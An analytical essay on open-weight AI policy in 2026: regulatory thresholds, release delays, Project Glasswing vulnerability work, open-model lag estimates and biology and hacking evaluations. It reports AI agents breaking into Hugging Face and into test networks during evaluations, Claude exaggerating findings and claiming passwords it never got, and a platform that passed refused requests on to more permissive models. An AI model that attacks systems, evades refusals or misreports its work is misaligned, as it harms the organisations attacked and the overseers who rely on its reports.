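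A fixed computing threshold also covers more models over time. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 calculations by July 2026, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models will come from firms well behind the frontier. In the three American states, the revenue threshold will limit those firms to the lighter duties. In Europe, the open-source exemption will shrink as ordinary models pass 10^25.

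So far, though, legislators have mostly moved thresholds in the other direction. New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and the limit for later ones is $3 million, down from $30 million.

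The change from spending to revenue especially helped open developers, because a laboratory that gives its models away may spend heavily on training and earn very little. Suppose a nonprofit uses $60 million in donations to train an open model with 3 × 10^25 calculations and earns $5 million a year from consulting. The three state laws would not apply to it, but the European law would impose its full duties for systemic risk. If complying cost $2 million a year, that would be 40% of the nonprofit's revenue. The fixed-cost argument is therefore much stronger against the European law than against the American ones.

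A revenue threshold does not help every open developer. The American laws count the revenue of affiliates, so a small team within a large company counts as large, and so does a start-up that a large company controls. That seems reasonable, since the parent company can pay for the audit.

The exemption also reduces safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. If a laboratory with little revenue published a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the American laws would require only a short report. Legislators who noticed this would be tempted to lower the threshold, so the critics are right not to treat it as permanent. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), calls exemptions for smaller developers the right structure but warns against letting AI companies alone set the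 thresholds.

### Duties an open developer cannot meet

Some legal duties would be a problem for open developers however rich they are. According to Mishcon de Reya, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot revoke a download, limit how fast someone uses the model on their own hardware, or restore safeguards that someone else has removed. A law that required any of these would rule out open weights for Meta as well as for a university. It would favour closed developers over open ones, which is different from favouring large firms over small ones. But it would still hurt many small firms, because start-ups that cannot train their own models often build on free ones.

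Monitoring is the mildest case under current law, because the American laws do not require developers to watch their users. A developer must report an incident only once it discovers or has enough information to suspect one. An open developer hears about fewer incidents, so it can comply while reporting fewer, and the public learns less. The EU Act goes further and requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents. An open developer can collect reports from users and hosting companies, but it cannot search for incidents on other people's machines.

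Withdrawing a model is harder. The three state laws do not give regulators a general power to order a withdrawal, and the security measures those laws require cover only "unreleased" weights. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. An open developer could only take down the files on its own site and ask hosting companies to do the same, and it is uncertain whether the Commission would accept that as compliance.

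Responsibility for other people's modifications is the least settled of the three. In California and New York, a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing, so someone who retrains a published model with less computing has no duties. A large developer that publishes weights must still assess the risks of doing so, because the laws count making a model available for modification as deployment. It also cannot dismiss a risk because another free model already gives the same dangerous information. All three laws disregard information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of this general kind.

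None of the three makes the developer automatically liable when someone retrains its model and causes harm. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may argue that another person was responsible. But the victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, and Mishcon de Reya note that no precedent covers a case where a published frontier model enabled a large attack. A company with billions in revenue can take that risk or insure against it, while a university or small nonprofit might decide not to publish its model, even though no safety law forbids it.

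Legislators can remove some of these problems by limiting a duty to the copies a developer controls, as Wiener did with the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. An open developer can then obey the law, but copies it doesn't control stay in use. If legislators want to be able to withdraw every copy of a dangerous model, they have to stop the developer from publishing it.

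## Whether the months before open models catch up protect the public or sales

A government could also delay the release of open models for some months instead of blocking it permanently. Supporters of a delay argue that dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, whose makers control who uses them, and that open models reach the same level some months later without those controls. In the meantime, they say, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses, so rules should preserve or lengthen that interval.

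Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, through which it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the aim was to give them time to repair their software before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

Critics reply that customers also cannot get an equivalent model cheaply during these months. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The sales at stake are large. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding tasks that had lifted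 Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A delay can protect both the public and a company's sales.

### Which models get dangerous abilities first

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023, and closed models have consistently done best. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, described Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, as making some of the largest jumps the institute had seen.

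Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated its lead. Bruce Schneier, who had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. According to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, eight open-weight models also detected a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos, a security engineer, replicated such findings by running older, commercially available Claude models inside a harness, a program that organises a model's work.

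Anthropic conceded in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. It claimed a bigger lead in finding the most sophisticated ones and in writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish, which supports that claim. Closed models therefore had a clear lead in carrying out whole attacks, but their lead in spotting flaws was much less certain.

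### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between an open model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to a general index of AI ability. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind by this measure and still score well below the best closed model.

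Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, but it used its own general index, which combines many tests and does not measure danger. AISI measured hacking directly and put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and also had them attack simulated networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, and AISI considers its comparisons on them weaker evidence because it used only a few.

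In October Epoch AI also published an estimate for hacking, which is listed in its *Open-weight models*. The estimate put GLM-5.3, the best open model on that measure, six to seven months behind.

| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
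| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures shows when an open model will match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking tasks. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. If that model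 trailed closed models by Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, it matched those from early 2026, before Mythos.

Other evidence suggests a shorter wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A programmer who blogs as jyn argued that a smaller version of the model had already made dangerous hacking possible for anyone, and that Glasswing was running out of time. When Anthropic published a similar warning in September, jyn noted that the company had a financial motive to steer people away from open models but thought the warning was right.

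Open models appear to catch up with closed ones two or three months sooner in general ability than in hacking, though this difference is rough because the estimates come from different tests and dates. Most customers pay for general ability. A rule that held back every open model that matched the general ability of recent closed ones would therefore start protecting sales some months before open models posed the danger that justified the rule.

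### What Mythos Preview's users repaired

Anthropic began with about 50 partners. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among them and reports that Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from industries it admitted had been thinly represented, such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to such tools, so the expanded group was a tiny fraction of those who had to prepare.

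Within weeks, partners with their own engineers had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in total. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of this result to its engineers' improved methods of directing the models. Mozilla had campaigned for openness since 2023, yet its security team wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

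Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday reported in October that the company credited AI-driven bug hunting, but that could include many models besides Mythos.

Open-source software fared much worse. Large companies and governments depend on it, but volunteers maintain many of the projects. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that it was early in the 90 days maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more patches soon.

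Anthropic's own ledger showed few fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked it in September, when the 90 days had passed for everything reported by May. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 flaws marked as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Even 421 is under 2% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had reported by then. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total at 217, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

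VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has its own reasons to question a rival source. The low share also doesn't mean that 98% of the findings leave software open to attack. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. These corrections narrow the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed but don't close it.

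Users also have to install a patch, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them without help. In October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, said that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

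So defenders can use the months before open models catch up, but some can use them better than others. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* forecast a temporary advantage for "well-resourced actors", which is roughly what happened. More time would do little for open-source projects while their maintainers cannot keep up with the reports they already have. In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source security, which it pays out in Claude credits. The credits may help people write patches faster, but they do not pay volunteers to review them.

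### How Hugging Face used an open model

The case for preserving the months before open models catch up also depends on defenders having the closed models and open ones mainly helping attackers. That assumption failed in July 2026, when Hugging Face could not get closed models to help it analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms most of what the press reported. The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Analysing it involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

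Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished a job in hours that would usually take days. No stolen passwords or attack data left its systems. Fortune (2026) later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quoted Hugging Face as saying they had "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it. A separate AI monitoring system had detected the intrusion, and the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped the company understand what the intruder had done, which is a smaller role than the phrase "fending off the attack" suggests.

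Hugging Face hosts open models, so the story helps its business. Even so, it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. It also advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only the month before. If a rule had delayed open models by three months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older one, perhaps with worse results. The delay would not have stopped the attack, which came from a closed developer's models.

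Closed developers can fix part of this problem. By May, Anthropic was letting approved security professionals use its models with some safeguards removed. But an organisation has to join such a scheme before it needs the access, and it would still have to send the attacker's data and its own compromised passwords to another company.

### What a month of delay is worth

An invented example shows what the seller gains. Suppose a closed model brings in $2 billion a month, and an equivalent open model would take 20% of those sales. Each month that the open model stays off the market is then worth $400 million in revenue to the seller:

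0.20 × $2 billion = $400 million

Six months would be worth $2.4 billion to the seller if nothing else changed. That figure depends only on the seller's sales and the share of customers who would leave, not on what defenders do with the time. If defenders spent one month repairing flaws that would have caused $3 billion of damage and were too overwhelmed to repair any the next, the seller would keep $400 million in both months. If only 1% of customers would have left, the seller would keep $20 million a month and the public would get the same protection.

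The delay also costs customers money. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, which is closed, cost an average of $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, which is open, cost $6.12, about 40% as much. If the same ratio held in the example, customers would be paying $400 million a month for work that the open model could do for about $160 million. The public would come out ahead only if the delay prevented more than the difference, about $240 million of harm a month.

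Counting repaired flaws cannot settle whether the delay before open models catch up protects the public, because attackers never use most flaws. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 had reached the American government's list of those known to be exploited. One repair in a hospital's software might protect the public more than a thousand repairs elsewhere.

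The effect on sales also depends on whose model is held back. Anthropic gave up sales of its own product when it kept Mythos Preview from the public between April and June, whereas a rule that holds back open models protects those sales. After June Anthropic no longer had to give them up, because it sold Fable, which offers Mythos's general abilities but blocks hacking work that attackers could also use. Open developers cannot enforce such a block, so a rule that every developer must withhold dangerous hacking abilities would keep only the open model off the market. The critics are right that such a rule protects sales, even if whoever writes it cares only about security.

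### Rules that would separate the two effects

The case for giving defenders time doesn't require the seller to profit from it. If sellers had to provide defenders with access for no more than the cost of the computing, they would make no profit from the defenders' need. Anthropic has gone only part of the way toward this. It gave its first partners credits, but since August its business customers have paid its standard rates to scan their code with Mythos 5.

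A fixed end date for restricted access would limit how long the seller could benefit. Z.ai set one when it announced GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners test the model while it held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is very short, since Anthropic found that a single serious flaw takes about that long to patch on average. The 90 days that the software industry customarily allows before disclosure would be more realistic.

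Some repairs would still be unfinished when the date arrived, and sellers would then ask for more time. Someone without a stake in the sales should decide whether to grant it, using a public record of what defenders had repaired since the previous decision. The record would need an outside auditor, because Anthropic's ledger and dashboard differed by a factor of two. If repairs had almost stopped, as they did in the ledger between September and November, more time would mainly benefit the seller.

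A delay triggered by a test of hacking ability would catch fewer harmless models than one triggered by a threshold of training compute or general ability, and ordinary customers would spend less time without an open alternative. An independent body could also decide who counts as a defender and approve them in advance, so that the next company in Hugging Face's position would not depend on a competitor's filters.

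A government could go further and charge closed developers for the months of protection. In the invented example, a 10% levy on the $400 million would raise $40 million a month. That is more than Anthropic's whole open-source security fund, and it would be cash that could pay maintainers to review and install the fixes.

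## Whether the dangers of open models were overstated

Delaying open models costs their customers money, so a government can justify a delay only if the models are dangerous. LeCun called the dangers of hacking and biological weapons "very widely overstated", while Amodei feared that open models would help attackers more than defenders, at least in biology.

The answer depends on the danger. People already use AI to hack, defraud and harass each other, which company records and court cases can document. Nobody is known to have used AI to start a pandemic, so the evidence about catastrophes of that size comes mostly from experiments. An AI system can also escape its developer's control and do harm that no person intended. Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to stop, but a model can escape control on its developer's own servers too.

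### Measuring what an open model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for judging marginal risk, the danger a released model adds beyond what search engines, older software and closed models already make possible. Several of the 25 researchers worked for Meta, Hugging Face or Mozilla's AI company, which all favoured openness, but their method can just as easily find that an open model adds substantial risk as that it adds little.

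An analyst using the framework identifies the threat and who poses it, then describes the danger and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much danger open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the use of AI to find software flaws. The table updates their answers with later events.

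| Step | Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | The same |
| Danger without open models | Attackers already had free automated tools and needed only one flaw | Closed models also find flaws in large numbers |
| Defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Selected defenders also get early access to the strongest closed models |
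| What open models add | No known case of criminals using them successfully for this | In a test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users |
| Ease of defence | Good, because defenders have better access to their own systems | Good for finding flaws, but volunteers cannot repair them fast enough |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them | Doubtful for defenders whose requests closed models refuse |

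In 2024 these answers meant that the marginal risk was low. The lower half of the table has changed most since then, so the 2024 conclusion is unreliable for today's models.

Kapoor and colleagues judged, however, that open models considerably increase the risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent, and they cited several real cases. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but an open image model lets someone prepare a version for one victim and share it with people who have no skill. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Such images were among the best-documented harms from open models, yet LeCun and the companies he accused argued mostly about extinction, weapons and hacking.

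The same researchers examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out steps in the analysis. This did not prove those studies wrong, but it did mean that many warnings about open models in 2023 had gone further than the evidence, as had many of the reassurances. The researchers did not consider an AI takeover.

The choice of comparison can also hide a growing danger. Before OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that it added little to the biological abilities of existing open models, which helped persuade OpenAI to publish. That is reasonable for one release but can go wrong over many. Suppose each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10%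 over the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6:

1.10^10 ≈ 2.6

The laws of California, New York and Illinois partly avoid this problem because they do not count other general AI models as existing sources of dangerous information.

### From monitoring to Chinese models

The letter that Mozilla helped organise in March 2024 asked the Commerce Department to judge open models by their marginal risk, and the department largely did. In July its telecommunications agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, because it thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials monitor open models by collecting evidence and comparing it with set thresholds, and act if necessary.

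That advice concerned the models of 2024 and went to a president who has since left office. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The government also built up its monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. Officials had measurements when they considered a ban on Chinese models in July 2026, but they don't appear to have agreed on what result would justify one.

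By November some members of Congress were as concerned about who makes open models as about what the models can do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report, compared Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. The committee found that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. It wanted the United States to build a competitive alternative, find out which models were running, share information about threats and punish illicit extraction from American models. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a real concern but a separate one from misuse, since a criminal can do as much harm with an American open model as with an equally capable Chinese one.

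### Novices in a laboratory

LeCun argued in 2023 that a terrorist with a language model would still need laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar claim.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus commonly used to carry genes into cells. The companies' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

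Three of the five tasks were central to the work. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the others, and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. For the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

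The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to 1,000 similar novices, that gives:

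without AI: 1,000 × 6.6% = 66 successes

with AI: 66 × 1.32 ≈ 87 successes, or anywhere from about 46 to 155

A result in this range would mean that AI did not turn most beginners into virologists. But a doubling is possible, and could matter a great deal if one success were enough to start a pandemic. The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

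The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped fund the trial. Companies that only wanted to spread fear would have had little reason to pay for an experiment that could ease that fear.

None of the models in the trial was open, but open models have improved since. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. CAISI did not compare the two models' biology skills, so the overall comparison is only a rough guide to what a novice could get from an open model today. It also found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

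### Trained scientists

Experienced people may gain more from AI because they can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Hong and colleagues offered this as one reason their novices did much worse than the models' test scores would suggest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by late 2025 models were beating its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. It also found that they outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed. These tests measure advice, and the trial with novices showed that much can go wrong when people try to turn advice into a finished experiment.

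In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence of five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people were working scientists and that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm." One request, which Anthropic blocked, was for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

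The details are less alarming than that warning. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from its stronger models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help. This supports Amodei's argument that a developer who controls access can reduce the danger. But the users behind the chikungunya request reached Claude through a platform that automatically passed refused requests to other, more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether those models were open, and if they were closed, restricting open weights would not have helped.

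The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous biological research. Most importantly, Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. A company can be unable to rule out a danger without having measured it, but Anthropic sells these models with the strict filters that such a danger would call for.

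The trial supports LeCun's argument about novices, within its limits. His broader statement that the biological danger is very widely overstated goes beyond the evidence, because no published trial has shown how much 2026 models help trained scientists in the laboratory.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The evidence on hacking is stronger because testers can let a model carry out an entire attack. In July 2026, officials at Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, and asked them to build working attacks, the most serious of which would run the attacker's own code on the target. They also had models attempt a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network.

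| Model | Weights | Ran its own code, out of 41 flaws | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, published after the test | 0 | 17 |
| Leading American models, average | Closed | 20 | 28.5 |

The averages hide a result that is uncomfortable for defenders of open models. Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights, completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, about three months earlier, in April. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. AISI estimated that an attempt of this length costs about $46 with GLM-5.2.

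This is good evidence that open models add something to a hacker's tools, since a search engine cannot carry out a 32-step attack. It is weaker evidence that they have made the world much more dangerous, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

Closed models have since overcome some of those limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a better-protected network with no deliberately planted attack route. Both OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every completed run, without human help, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

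AISI listed many reservations, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections. The network had automatic defences but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he still called the result a significant step up.

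Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one estimate of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if that lag held, an open model would match its cyber capabilities in March or April 2027. The lag might change, but a government that waited for proof that an open model had caught up would be acting after the weights were public. LeCun's claim that the danger of hacking is very widely overstated looks much weaker than his claim about novices in biology.

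### Why open models leave few records

Most of the documented misuse of powerful AI systems involves closed models, probably because closed developers can see what their users do, rather than because open models are safer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could report its biology cases partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Moonshot cannot see what people do with Kimi K3 on their own machines.

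The lack of similar reports about open models is therefore weak evidence that people are not misusing them, though it is not evidence that they are. Investigators sometimes find an open model on a criminal's computer, and victims can report an attack, but neither kind of evidence necessarily shows which model the attacker used. Restricting open weights because of misuse that nobody has observed would mean relying on tests of what the models can do, so the quality of those tests matters a great deal.

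### The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 report

Even a developer's own records may not persuade outsiders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

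Some security specialists had more specific doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. He also said that the techniques were familiar and that existing defences could detect them. Anthropic itself had acknowledged that only a few of the attacks succeeded, and that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

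LeCun was therefore right that outsiders could not check the most striking claim, which was how much of the work Claude had done. But AISI's later tests make a largely automated attack much more plausible. They showed that a model could break into a simulated network in 2026, which does not establish how much an earlier model did against real targets in 2025.

His accusation also had a weakness, because the attackers had used Anthropic's closed model. The report embarrassed the company and gave little evidence on whether open models were more dangerous, so it was an awkward example to use against open competitors. Anthropic could at least ban the accounts, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

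### Making safeguards last

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can train the model to stop refusing requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to prompt into breaking its rules than other Chinese open models, but resistance to such prompts does not protect a model from retraining.

Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. Even 10,000 steps of further training on such text gave the models little of this knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, for example by a search tool. They were also far smaller than the leading open models, so the method may work less well on larger models.

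Modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have studied, is meant to confine risky knowledge to one part of a model so that a developer can remove that part before publishing the rest. A skilled attacker might still teach the model the removed knowledge, but would need data, computing power and expertise that a casual misuser doesn't have.

Both approaches probably work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out much of virology and still offer a good programming assistant. But finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as repairing it, so removing that knowledge would also remove a large part of what customers want. Durable safeguards are therefore unlikely to free governments from having to choose between accepting the risk of hacking and restricting the weights.

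### LeCun's doubts about language models

LeCun is calm about the dangers partly because he has a low opinion of the technology. In October 2023 he said that language models could not plan or truly reason. In the 2026 speech that Belshaw transcribed, he called them "not very smart" and said they were mainly good at storing knowledge and repeating it at the right time. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

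His 2023 statement does not describe the models of 2026. To get through Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, combined information from different machines and built their own tools. By most definitions, that involves planning and reasoning.

His newer view fits the evidence better, because hacking is largely coding and a model can check whether a break-in has worked. But the view undermines his conclusion. If language models are good at coding in particular, they are good at what a cyberattack requires, yet he dismissed the danger of cyberattacks in the same speech.

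His argument has more support in biology. He argues that language models deal badly with the physical world. The novices in Boston easily got step-by-step instructions but still struggled at the laboratory bench. He also predicted that AI would not reach human-level intelligence within two or three years, which nobody can check yet.

### The "black box" claim

In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Developers can see every weight in a neural network but cannot read from the weights why it gives a particular answer. One of that year's best-known results in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, came from Anthropic in October and concerned a model with a single layer, while large models have dozens.

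Open models were still hard to evaluate in 2026. AISI could examine every weight of GLM-5.2, but when it stalled partway through the simulated network attack, AISI could not tell from the record of its steps whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The House committee warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests would miss.

This matters to the case for openness because the firm had used the claim to vouch for the integrity of open models. Outsiders can search published weights for hidden behaviour, which they can hardly do with a closed model. But as Kapoor and colleagues observed, access to the weights makes some kinds of scrutiny possible and does not guarantee that anyone carries them out. A search may also miss hidden behaviour that is present.

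### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known incidents of 2026 were break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models during tests. Neither case involved a criminal downloading a model and removing its safeguards.

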